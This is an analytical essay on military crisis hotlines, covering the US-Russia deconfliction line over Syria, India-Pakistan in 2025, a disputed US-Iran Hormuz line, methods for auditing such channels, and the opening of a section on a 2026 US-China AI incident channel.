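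Colonel Robert Hamilton led the new cell, which had four interpreters, and tells the story in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022). Townsend wanted the interpreters in the room so that he could mute the telephone and ask what the Russian had really meant. The work also differed from keeping aircraft apart. Both sides could see most aircraft on radar, but nobody knew where all of the dozens of armed groups were, and some kept changing sides.

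Washington limited what its officers could say. Congress had barred military cooperation with Russia, so the Pentagon insisted that it was only keeping forces apart, and officers gave the Russians just enough information to stay out of the way. President Putin complained in October 2015 that he had asked the Americans for targets, then asked where Russia should not bomb, and got no answer to either. Answering the second question might have made some people safer, but a list of places to spare would also have shown Russia where to find the American-backed rebels it was bombing.

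### What Russia's suspension meant

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield in response to a chemical attack that had killed more than 80 civilians. American officers believed up to 100 Russian troops were there and used the line to warn the Russians shortly before the strike. None of the Russians was hurt, according to Gulf News' *US-Russia hotline is buzzing even after Syria strike*. The Russians could have passed the warning on to the Syrians, but Washington evidently thought this a smaller risk than killing Russians.

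Within hours the Russian defence ministry said it had suspended cooperation under the memorandum, TASS reported. American officials said the same day that Russia had privately agreed to keep the line open (Associated Press, *US officials say military hotline with Russia remains open*, 2017). Three days later commanders on both sides were still in close contact, according to The Washington Times. By late May calls had increased. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, said Russian officers had even acknowledged a problem when the Americans complained about a fighter that harassed a tanker aircraft on 9 May.

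The suspension therefore seems to have changed Moscow's public position but very little of what its officers did. Most of this evidence is American, and the Pentagon had an interest in appearing to have the danger under control. But a Russian analyst, Andrei Frolov, took a similar view, telling The Moscow Times in *What Is the Syria Air Safety Agreement Russia Just Tore Up* that the announcement let Russia save face. He also thought the memorandum had always been a token gesture, because both air forces already had their own safety procedures. That is hard to reconcile with a dozen calls a day, though the number of calls also grew because the airspace was getting more crowded. Military Times' *US increases use of deconfliction hotline with Russia* (2017) reported that American-backed forces were by then within a couple of kilometres of Raqqa, the Islamic State's capital.

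In June, pro-Assad forces attacked a town held by the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a mainly Kurdish force backed by the United States. The coalition called the Russians, but the attack continued, and a few hours later an American F-18 shot down a Syrian jet that had bombed near SDF fighters. Russia said the Americans had not used the line and again announced that it would stop using it. Four days later, a coalition spokesman said the line was in use, according to AFP's *Syria hotline for US and Russia still in use* (2017). The two accounts of the shootdown may be compatible, since the coalition could have called about the attack on the town without calling again before it fired on the jet.

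### What the calls could stop

The line worked best when the side receiving the call had made a mistake. In September 2016, coalition aircraft targeting the Islamic State near Deir ez-Zor mistakenly killed dozens of Syrian soldiers. Russian officers called to object, and the coalition stopped the strikes once it got the message. An American investigation published that November found that the Russian caller had waited 27 minutes for his usual contact, although he could have told the officer on duty. The aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes during the wait. Regular contacts make these calls easier, but anyone on duty needs to be able to take an urgent message.

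Calls did much less to stop attacks that the other side intended. In June 2016 Russian aircraft hit the al-Tanf garrison with cluster munitions. American officers used the line to call them off, but 90 minutes later the Russians struck again and ignored calls on the agreed emergency frequencies. In 2017 Russian forces dropped shells and missiles just in front of advancing SDF troops, which Hamilton's colleagues called "dirt strikes". The Russians would announce that they had seen the Islamic State in the area, and the Americans would reply that SDF and American troops were there. In most cases the strike went ahead, and the call gave the Russians a record of having asked.

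Russian officers also created danger to get talks they wanted. Through the summer they had asked for a zone of their own, 130 kilometres wide and 30 deep, on the eastern bank of the Euphrates, which the two sides used as the boundary between their forces, but the Americans kept refusing. On the night before the two delegations met in Amman that September, Russian and Syrian troops crossed the river. They came out of the talks with an area of a few square kilometres on the eastern bank.

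A second round of talks in Amman extended the boundary to the Iraqi border. Government lawyers in Washington objected to a few words, and Hamilton never heard what Moscow decided. He says both sides generally respected the line anyway, but coalition figures show Russian and Syrian aircraft crossing it six to eight times a day late that year, about a tenth of all flights. Still, the commanders kept most of their forces apart for months using a document that neither capital had approved.

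### Khasham, February 2018

The deadliest fight between Americans and Russians in the war began in the small box on the eastern bank. In the first week of February 2018, about 30 American commandos working with the SDF at a gas plant near the town of Khasham watched a force of Syrian soldiers, militiamen and Russian mercenaries gather nearby. The times below come from a New York Times reconstruction, republished by SBS as *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*, and from Harrigian's account in CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018).

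| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Preceding week | American officers remind the Russians by telephone that coalition troops hold the position |
| 7 February, 3 p.m. | The force starts edging towards the plant |
| 8:30 p.m. | Three tanks come within a mile |
| About 10 p.m. | A column of armoured vehicles drives towards the outpost |
| About 10:30 p.m. | The attackers open fire; for 15 minutes American officers urge the Russians to stop them |
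| Next three hours | After warning shots, American aircraft and artillery strike the attackers |
| About 2 a.m. | The attackers retreat and the Americans cease fire |

No Americans were hurt. According to documents that The New York Times obtained, 200 to 300 of the attackers died. An early Pentagon estimate was about 100. Russian officials at first acknowledged that four Russian citizens had died.

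Harrigian said the line was open before, during and after the battle and that the conversations remained "professional". But the Russian officers said they did not control the fighters, although the Americans had heard Russian on the fighters' radios. "The Russian high command in Syria assured us it was not their people," Defense Secretary Jim Mattis later told senators. He said he had then directed Dunford to have the force annihilated, whereas Harrigian said the commander on the ground made the decision. Both could be right, because a commander under fire needs no permission to shoot back, while a request for bombers may well have gone higher.

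Outsiders still do not know whether the Russian officers were lying. The mercenaries reportedly belonged to Wagner, which trained at Russian defence ministry bases and was run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, an associate of Putin's. A Prigozhin company had a contract entitling it to a quarter of the output of oil and gas facilities it secured, so the attack may have been partly commercial. Weiss and Ng cite Russian press reports of hostility between Prigozhin and the defence ministry, so the officers on the telephone may really have had no say in the attack. But they also cite reported American intercepts in which Prigozhin told senior officials that a Russian minister had approved it.

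In the first version, the warning never reached anyone with authority over the attackers, because whoever had that authority was outside the Russian military's chain of command. In the second, it reached people who could have acted but chose not to. The Americans at the gas plant could not tell which had happened, and knowing would not have changed what they needed to do.

The denial, whether or not it was a lie, led to hundreds of deaths on the Russian side, but it may also have made the wider crisis easier to contain. Once the Russian command had said that the attackers were not its people, the Americans could bomb them without attacking Russia, and Moscow could not easily retaliate for men it had disowned. The Russian military did not respond.

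The next warning seems to have worked better. According to Roblin's *Did Russia and America Almost Go to War in Syria?*, the Pentagon saw another Syrian force building up on 2 March and called the Russians, and no attack followed. If the call prevented an attack, the February bombing had probably made the warning more convincing.

### Ukraine and the Black Sea drone

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Pentagon opened a similar line between U.S. European Command in Stuttgart and the Russian defence ministry. It was meant to prevent "miscalculation, military incidents, and escalation", according to a senior official quoted in Defense One's *US, Russia Agree to Deconfliction Hotline As Putin’s Attack On Ukraine Escalates* (2022). The Russians answered when the Americans tested it, according to The Moscow Times' *US, Russian Militaries Set Up Deconfliction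 Line* (2022).

By late November 2022, the United States and Russia had used their military hotline once, apart from tests. An official told Reuters that the Americans had called to express concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine, but did not describe the incident (*U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*). The National's *US and Russia have used 'deconfliction' line once so far* (2022) noted that nobody used the line on 15 November, when a stray missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member.

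American pilots were not flying over Ukraine, so duty officers had no shared airspace to divide and no strikes to warn each other about. This helps explain why the line had only one known call in nine months, compared with 15 or 20 a day over Syria. That call was about how Russia was fighting its war, which a duty officer in Moscow could do little to change.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea, dumped fuel on it and, according to the Pentagon, hit its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched and said the drone had lost control while manoeuvring, after entering airspace that Russia had restricted for the war.

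Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, the next day, and General Milley spoke to Gerasimov. Less than six weeks earlier, China's defence ministry had refused Austin's call about the balloon. Russia was fighting a country that Washington was arming, so it had at least as much reason to take offence, but it accepted the call and stressed that the Americans had asked for it.

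The ministers did not agree on what had happened. Austin said that the United States would keep flying wherever international law allowed, and Shoigu blamed American surveillance for the incident. The Pentagon published video of the interception the day after they spoke. But the calls could let each side hear that the other was not preparing to escalate, which mattered more than the fate of a drone. American officials then told CNN that they had moved drone flights further south, partly to avoid provocation. If so, Moscow had benefited from the collision without losing anything by discussing it.

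### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since shortly after their 1971 war. It outlasted most other contact in the spring of 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, the two governments expelled each other's military attachés and cut their embassy staffs, but the directors' offices still discussed the firing along the line that divides Kashmir.

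India struck targets in Pakistan early on 7 May. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said that he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart just afterwards to explain the strikes, and that Pakistan brusquely refused and told him to expect a severe response. Three days of drone, missile and artillery attacks followed.

On 10 May, after India had hit several Pakistani air bases, the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, sought a call with his Indian counterpart. India's foreign ministry said the request came through Pakistan's embassy in Delhi at 12:37 p.m. Indian time because the Pakistani side was having technical trouble getting through on the hotline. By the ministry's timeline, the generals spoke at 3:35 and agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5:00. President Trump announced the ceasefire at about 5:25, before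 either government did. Each side accused the other of breaking it that evening, but it held, and the generals spoke again on 12 May.

Trump said that the United States had mediated. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter directly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President JD Vance had been telephoning leaders in both countries during the previous two days. The hotline alone cannot explain the timing, since the same two offices had failed to arrange a conversation on 7 May. This time Pakistan wanted to talk and India was willing to listen. American pressure may have brought about that change, or, as Indian officials say, the strikes on the air bases may have. The public record does not show which was responsible.

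A mediator such as Rubio can report that both governments are ready to stop, but he cannot give thousands of gunners and pilots their orders. They need the same hour and the same list of what to stop doing, from the person who commands them. The two directors settled both in one conversation. The trouble with the line on 10 May also shows that an embassy with a skeleton staff can be a useful backup.

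### The disputed line to Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In June, at talks in Switzerland mediated by Pakistan and Qatar, American and Iranian negotiators agreed on a crisis line for the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. According to *US, Iran establish Hormuz crisis hotline to safeguard shipping* (Stephen, 2026), the line was meant to prevent clashes at sea during 60 days of negotiations.

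Iran and the United States then disagreed about whether they had a direct line for the Strait of Hormuz. On 26 June Hossein Mohebbi, spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose boats patrol the strait, denied that there was one, according to RIA Novosti's *КСИР опроверг данные о прямом канале связи с США по Ормузскому проливу* (2026). The next day an Iranian security source confirmed that a line existed but said it was political rather than military, according to Press TV's *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry repeated on 30 June that the two militaries had no channel. An anonymous American official told The Wall Street Journal that the Guards and U.S. Central Command had a channel and had already used it, according to Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об открытии канала связи между военными Ирана и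 США* (2026).

Nobody has described a particular call, so the claim that a line between the forces worked is unproven. The Iranian denials do not disprove it, because the Guards would have found it awkward to admit taking calls from the command that had been bombing them. In Syria, Russian officers kept using a line that Moscow had twice announced it was cutting. The White House, however, wanted to show that the Swiss talks had produced something. Diplomats might also have passed messages to the Guards, and each government could have described that arrangement differently.

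The line, whatever form it took, did not prevent fighting for long. By 27 July American forces were bombing Iran around the strait, and their commander had reportedly recommended stopping because the bombing had achieved most of what it could, according to Press TV's *CENTCOM chief urges halt to Strait of Hormuz bombing over 'limited' impact* (2026). Pavithran's *Fact-check* (2026) reports that by the autumn Central Command was publicly rebutting Iranian claims to have seized tankers and attacked the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln.

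### When commanders keep talking

The Syrian and Kashmiri lines outlasted political contact because both armies needed them for daily work. Russian pilots were as exposed to a collision as American ones, so actually cutting the line to punish Washington would have endangered Moscow's own crews. The officers also talked in private, about matters they could settle themselves. The European Leadership Network's *The US-Russia military hotline in Europe* (2022) adds that the Syrian line survived because the Pentagon kept it separate from cooperation with Russia. Officers could therefore use it without implying that relations were good.

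The "seatbelts for speeders" objection, that a hotline encourages risk-taking, partly applies to Syria too. When the Russians crossed the Euphrates, a meeting was already arranged at which they could use the crossing to negotiate a better boundary. But they had also taken risks at al-Tanf, where talks gained them nothing, so the line was at most one reason they took risks.

A deconfliction line is hard to protect against denial because it depends on each end answering for the forces on its side. If an officer says "those are not ours," the line may still be open, but the caller has nobody to bargain with and must treat the force as an ordinary enemy. When a government may be hiding its role, it is therefore more useful for the caller to state which troops are at a given place and what will happen to anyone who attacks them than to ask the government to admit involvement. The government can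 then withdraw its people without acknowledging them.

The Americans did roughly this for the SDF in September 2017. After Russian jets bombed a position that SDF fighters shared with coalition advisers, they told the Russians that any strike on the SDF could mean direct combat with the United States. Accepting responsibility for a force that was not their own made the warning credible but also tied them to whatever that force did next. Similar responsibility caused trouble at al-Tanf, where Washington had promised not to support attacks on the Syrian government from the protected zone around the base, but some of the rebels it sheltered there attacked anyway. An American official told the researcher Sam Heller that the Syrian government "probably sees us as duplicitous and liars".

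## Judging whether a channel works

Over Syria, duty officers usually learned within hours whether a call had worked, because the aircraft either turned away or dropped their bombs. Other channels are harder to judge. Operators have tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour for six decades, but their logs can only show that the equipment works, not whether the hotline has ever prevented a war.

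### Four things to measure

An assessor can ask whether a link functions, whether governments use it, whether the other side answers in time, and whether the exchange changes what anyone does.

| Question | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link function? | Logs of tests, faults and repairs, for the backup as well | Testing the machines but not the route to the leader's desk |
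| Do governments use it? | A full list of messages, and of emergencies in which nobody sent one | Counting only the famous uses |
| Does the other side answer in time? | Clock times from both ends, compared with the speed of the event | Treating an acknowledgement as a reply |
| Does it change what happens? | Orders, minutes or interviews from the receiving side | Crediting the line because the crisis ended |

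Broken equipment is the easiest problem to find. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of the evidence on hotlines by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that a farmer in Finland ploughed through the hotline's cable in 1965. Operators tested the line every hour, so they could not have missed the break for long.

Use is harder to count because Washington and Moscow have never released an official list of the times they used their hotline. The occasions when nobody used a line also matter. In March 2022, India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake and Pakistan prepared to retaliate, but reportedly neither side used their hotline. In December 1984, Moscow is said to have used its hotline to warn Washington about a stray missile that came down in Finland. *Call Me Maybe* treats that as a possible success but finds little historical evidence for it.

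How quickly an answer must come depends on the event. A reply after 20 hours would satisfy the annex to the Defense Telephone Link, but it would not help a captain with an aircraft closing on his ship.

The best evidence that a message had an effect comes from the receiving side, as when Johnson's 1967 denial about the carriers led Moscow to check with its own ships. Few exchanges have left such clear evidence.

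An assessor can learn very little from the number of agreements two governments have signed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that China values negotiating crisis mechanisms as a way to repair relations, while its leaders doubt the value of rapid communication in a crisis. Improving relations can also produce both a new hotline and a peaceful end to the next dispute, without the hotline contributing to the peace.

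### The incident counts

Supporters of the 1972 agreement often say that it cut serious incidents from more than 100 a year to about 40. According to Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, the higher number is for the late 1960s, and the lower one is Navy Secretary Lehman's figure for "potentially dangerous" incidents between June 1982 and June 1983. Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, took Lehman's figure from the scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, who cited The Washington Post.

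Pedrozo gives the same two numbers but says the fall took only two years. He cites an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and one of them has probably misreported Lehman's figure. A fall of 60 per cent within two years would be strong evidence that the agreement caused it, but over more than a decade many other things could have done so.

The starting figure is also uncertain. A 1972 study covering six years found only 79 incidents, or about 13 a year. Winkler (2017), in *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories*, thinks this was a fraction of the real number, because many reports never reached higher command. Lehman's 40 is 60 per cent below 100 a year but about three times 13. Neither comparison is sound, because the people counting used different definitions and different sets of reports.

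Longer lists of incidents do not settle whether the 1972 agreement worked. Bogart, in *Book Review*, says that Winkler's history lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since. The book ends in 2016, so the averages are about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, but the later total includes encounters with China.

The earlier encounters were much deadlier. Air duels killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960, according to a passage by Winkler that the Hampton Roads Naval Museum quotes. But air incidents fell steeply years before the agreement, once American reconnaissance satellites were working, because the United States no longer needed to send so many aircraft to the edge of Soviet territory.

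Incidents at sea were still few in 1982 and 1983, when US–Soviet relations were very bad, so détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, cannot fully explain their decline. Détente is the most obvious rival explanation, since it helped to produce the agreement and might have calmed the two navies without one. A drop in contact between the fleets cannot explain the low count either. According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, changes in American policy and strategy brought the two navies into greater contact after several benign years, yet with small exceptions their conduct remained correct.

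Other causes are harder to rule out. By the early 1970s both navies were sending spy ships and aircraft close to the other's forces, so each had something to lose if they harassed each other. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, count this shared vulnerability among the reasons for the agreement, but it would have encouraged restraint even without an agreement. The Soviet navy also had ten more years to train the kind of young captains who worried their superiors in 1971.

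The agreement also looks more effective if the count of incidents starts in 1970 rather than 1969. Redden and Saunders report a marked drop in incidents from late 1968 through 1969, after the United States had offered talks but before the Soviet Union accepted. Incidents rose again in 1970, starting with a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships.

Changes in reporting probably have the opposite effect, raising later counts and hiding some of the improvement. The agreement gave crews a reason to report encounters they might once have ignored, and cameras have since made violations easier to document, as Moss noted for the U.S. Naval Institute.

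The agreement probably did reduce harassment, but nobody can say by how much. The US Navy wrote in an instruction, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that it had "greatly reduced friction", but that is one party's judgment. Stronger evidence is that each navy gave up particular practices after the other complained. Chai lists the lack of publicity among the reasons for the agreement's success, but it has also kept outsiders from seeing the records that would show the extent of that success.

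### Incidents per encounter

A yearly count of incidents depends on both how often ships meet and how badly their crews behave when they do. The published figures for the 1972 agreement don't include the number of encounters. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 encounters a year in the late 1960s and 100 of them became serious incidents, a rate of 10 per cent. If encounters had since fallen to 400 a year, Lehman's 40 incidents would be the same rate, but if there were still 1,000, the rate would have fallen to 4 per cent.

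| Encounters in 1982–83 | Incidents | Incidents per 100 encounters | Conduct since the late 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 10 | No better |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4 | Better |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2 | Much better |

If the fleets were in greater contact by then, as Winkler says, the rows near the bottom of the table are closer to the truth, and the yearly count understates the improvement. The yearly count still matters for the risk of war, because each incident could escalate. But it is a poor test of the rules, because it also falls when ships spend less time at sea.

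*Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that Chinese ships now sail more often in European waters and European ships in Asian ones. SIPRI expects more incidents of close tracking and says it is unclear how well the existing arrangements will cope. Because encounters are likely to become more common, a rising number of incidents over the next decade would not prove that the arrangements had failed.

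There is too little public data to calculate a rate of dangerous encounters off China. Redden and Saunders infer that most Chinese pilots fly safely, because so many American flights and Chinese interceptions pass without comment. They could not tell from open sources whether dangerous encounters were becoming more frequent. They also think that China sometimes creates risk on purpose to discourage American surveillance. An auditor should therefore count deliberate harassment separately from mistakes where the evidence allows.

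Some analysts doubt that incidents matter much. The EastWest Institute's *What Two Russian Jets Can Teach Us about the South China Sea* argues that harassment reflects a bad relationship rather than threatening to make it worse. It points out that hundreds of serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies never led to an exchange of fire.

Winkler's two lists contain about 550 encounters, none of which started a war. That rules out a very high risk of war per encounter, but the risk could still have been either negligible or large enough to worry both governments. If each encounter had carried a risk of one in 10,000, a clean record would have been almost certain. If each had carried a risk of one in 500, there would still have been about one chance in three of getting through all 550 without a war.

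### Experiments and war games

There is very little quantitative research on hotlines. *Call Me Maybe* found no war game that compared crises with and without a hotline, and no study that could separate a hotline's effect from everything else going on in a crisis.

The review includes its own small count, based on the declassified hotline messages of June 1967. It classes 85.7 per cent as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. These percentages fit a total of 21 messages, split 18, one and two. The count shows that leaders mostly used the line to calm things down, but not whether they succeeded. It also gives every message equal weight, although Kosygin's single threat alarmed Washington more than all the others.

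Survey experiments have tested the effects of leaders' messages, though not hotlines. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2024) measured how compromise, war and a foreign government's rhetoric affected approval of a president. Aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader raised the approval a president could expect from going to war and made compromise less attractive. But voters do not hear a hotline message unless somebody publishes it, and the experiment did not test what leaders do in private.

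In February 2026 diplomats, policy specialists and engineers in Geneva played through a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. Damage to undersea cables cut their internet and secure military links, and other failures followed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), the players became increasingly unable to tell deception from technical failure. They tried to communicate through social media and public speeches instead, which created new doubts about what to believe. No group played the same crisis with working links, so the exercise cannot show how much harm the failures did. The institute is also promoting its own backup communication system.

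A proper test is feasible. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. *Call Me Maybe* proposes a similar game for hotlines, in which researchers would randomly assign teams to face the same nuclear crisis with either a working line or a broken one. Players who know they are in a game may be bolder than real leaders, but that would affect both groups. It would be harder to recreate an official's fear of answering without permission, which seems to matter a great deal in Beijing.

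Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists a one-year project on hotlines and ending wars, run by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute. Donors fund such work partly because even a tiny effect could save many lives. *Call Me Maybe* assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, and a one-in-five chance that such a war grows from a million deaths to a billion. If a line that survived the first attacks prevented that growth in one case out of a thousand, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. But the one in a thousand is a guess, and *Call Me Maybe* acknowledges that hotlines might even make escalation more likely. If they caused that growth equally often, they would add about 2,000 deaths a year on average.

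### Why anyone believes an enemy

Rivals can sometimes coordinate without communicating. Each may stop at a river because it expects the other to stop there. Thomas Schelling, who helped suggest the Washington–Moscow hotline, called this tacit bargaining and thought it a risky way to limit a war. Open desert may have no obvious place to stop, but two armies that can talk can agree on an arbitrary line or hour, as India and Pakistan did when they chose five o'clock. This takes little trust if both already want to stop.

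A message is harder to believe when the sender might gain by lying. Its value as evidence then depends on how much more likely the sender would be to send it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a missile has hit a ship, and the ship's government thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. The other side would say it was an accident after 95 of every 100 real accidents, but also after 80 of every 100 attacks, because it loses nothing by lying. Of every 175 such messages, 95 would be true, so receiving one raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 54 per cent.

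Suppose the other side also turns its nearby ships around, where the victim can see them. It might do that after 90 of every 100 accidents but only 10 of every 100 attacks, since an attacker would want the ships in place for another strike. If an accident and an attack seemed equally likely before the ships turned, the chance of an accident is now 90 per cent. The message helps by explaining the movement, but the victim is persuaded mostly by the movement itself, because it would put an attacker at a disadvantage.

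A statement that the receiver can check is also believable, and it requires less of the sender. Johnson's denial about the carriers was believable because the Soviets could check it. A reputation for accuracy also helps, because a government that expects to need the line again has something to lose if it is caught lying. But even an honest sender may pass on an ally's doubtful word, as Johnson did over Syria, so honesty alone does not make a message reliable.

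Any channel can carry false messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* warns that governments may refuse to respond or use a channel to coerce, and that outsiders may forge messages or sabotage the network. Forgery is a realistic concern, since a Russian prankster once reached the former Polish president Andrzej Duda by telephone while pretending to be the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

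Stalling is harder to detect, because "we are investigating" is often true. A government that wants time to move its forces can send the same words as one still trying to find its own ship. The receiver can ask for a fixed time for the next message and for forces to hold their positions until then. A government that is honestly confused loses little by agreeing. If the other government refuses, the receiver should rely more on what it can see and less on what it is told.

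### Finding the weakest step

All six steps from an incident to action must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. In this invented example, one side needs to warn the other after an incident.

| Step | Chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the incident | 95% |
| One side sends a message | 95% |
| Someone answers | 30% |
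| It reaches a person with authority | 95% |
| That person believes it | 95% |
| That person acts on it | 95% |

If five steps in a warning each succeed 95 per cent of the time and the chance of an answer is 30 per cent, the warning works 23 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ × 0.30). Perfecting one of the five good steps raises this to only 24 per cent, and perfecting all five raises it to 30 per cent. Doubling the chance of an answer to 60 per cent raises it to 46 per cent. If the problem is that nobody has permission to pick up the phone, spending money on better cables would be a waste.

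The calculation is valid only if each figure is conditional on the step before. The 95 per cent for reaching someone with authority must be a share of answered messages, not of all messages sent. Peacetime tests can mislead in the same way, because staff who always answer a test call may not answer a call that makes an accusation.

Repairing one step can also weaken the next. Suppose the extra answers come from junior officers who pass a message upward only half the time. The warning would then work about 35 per cent of the time instead of 46. That would still be a large improvement, but the weakest step for those calls would now be passing the message up within the other government.

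Real figures for these steps are hard to get because crises are rare. If a government had answered three urgent calls out of ten, its true rate of answering could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A few more answered calls after a reform would not prove that the reform had worked. Drills can supply more cases if they resemble real crises.

### A checklist for drills and audits

Each government can run most of these drills alone, with its own officials playing the other side. Only a joint drill can test whether the rival's staff respond, and both governments must agree on how to mark the drill messages so that nobody mistakes one for a real alarm.

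1. Start with the crew of a ship or aircraft, not with the hotline operator. Measure how long the first report takes to become a message.
2. Choose a Sunday or a public holiday, and do not tell the duty staff the hour.
3. Send something unwelcome, such as a report of a collision with deaths on both sides. A greeting tests only the equipment.
4. Record separately when the message arrived, when someone acknowledged it, when a person with authority read it, and when a useful reply left.
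5. Make the named official unavailable. Check that the deputy has written authority to confirm basic facts without asking anyone. Speakers at the Geneva workshop stressed that even a robust line fails if those at either end are hesitant to respond.
6. Cut the main link halfway through and see whether both ends move to the same backup.
7. In a drill within one government, slip in a forged message and a sincere but mistaken one. The staff should catch the forgery by its missing security code, and the mistake by asking for a detail they can check.
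8. Log every close encounter, including the safe ones, and keep the definition of an incident the same from year to year. If the definition has to change, count one year both ways.
9. Grade incidents by severity. SIPRI suggests sending the most dangerous, which it calls "red light" incidents, to a dedicated bilateral channel.
10. List the emergencies in which nobody used the line, and ask the officials on duty why.
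11. Take a sample of last year's complaints and trace each to an order, a change in training or a refusal. If the auditors find only minutes of meetings, they should report that they found no effect.

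## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a line for incidents involving artificial intelligence, the newest channel between their countries. Ten weeks later, neither government had explained publicly which events the line covers, who answers it or how quickly. The two countries cannot hold a realistic drill until they have said who will answer.

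### What the two governments agreed

The two presidents had agreed in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI, the first since May 2024. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded American export controls on AI chips, which Beijing had most wanted to reopen. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, but Chinese officials did not comment on the proposal.

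Within a week, both governments had listed the channel among the results of Xi's state visit. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own list the next day. Each has only a few lines on AI, in nearly identical wording. According to the two documents, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments would hold a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

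The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026". They evidently mean the same technology, but they will need one definition in both languages before they can write a duty to report. An ambiguous word for "sorry" helped them resolve a crisis in 2001, but ambiguity about what to report would let each government believe that the other had broken its promise.

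China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), mentions the planned military memorandum on crisis communication separately from the AI channel. The channel therefore appears to be a civilian line, though neither government has said so.

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the arrangement followed American thinking. The reporter said China had favoured broad international rules, while Washington wanted only safety talks and alerts between particular parties, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum. He said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue, which he called part of building a stable relationship, Xinhua reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science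 and technology director, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two governments disagree about almost everything around the channel, and a narrow alert line may be the most that both will accept.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release and ways of keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. China's public summary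 of the agreement did not mention promptness, testing before release or keeping humans in command.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as subjects for cooperation. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel.

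By early December, there was no public sign that the planned November dialogue had taken place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

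The most important details are still missing. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that both points were still unclear, and found no information on who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has published a time limit for a reply.

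### What an AI incident looks like

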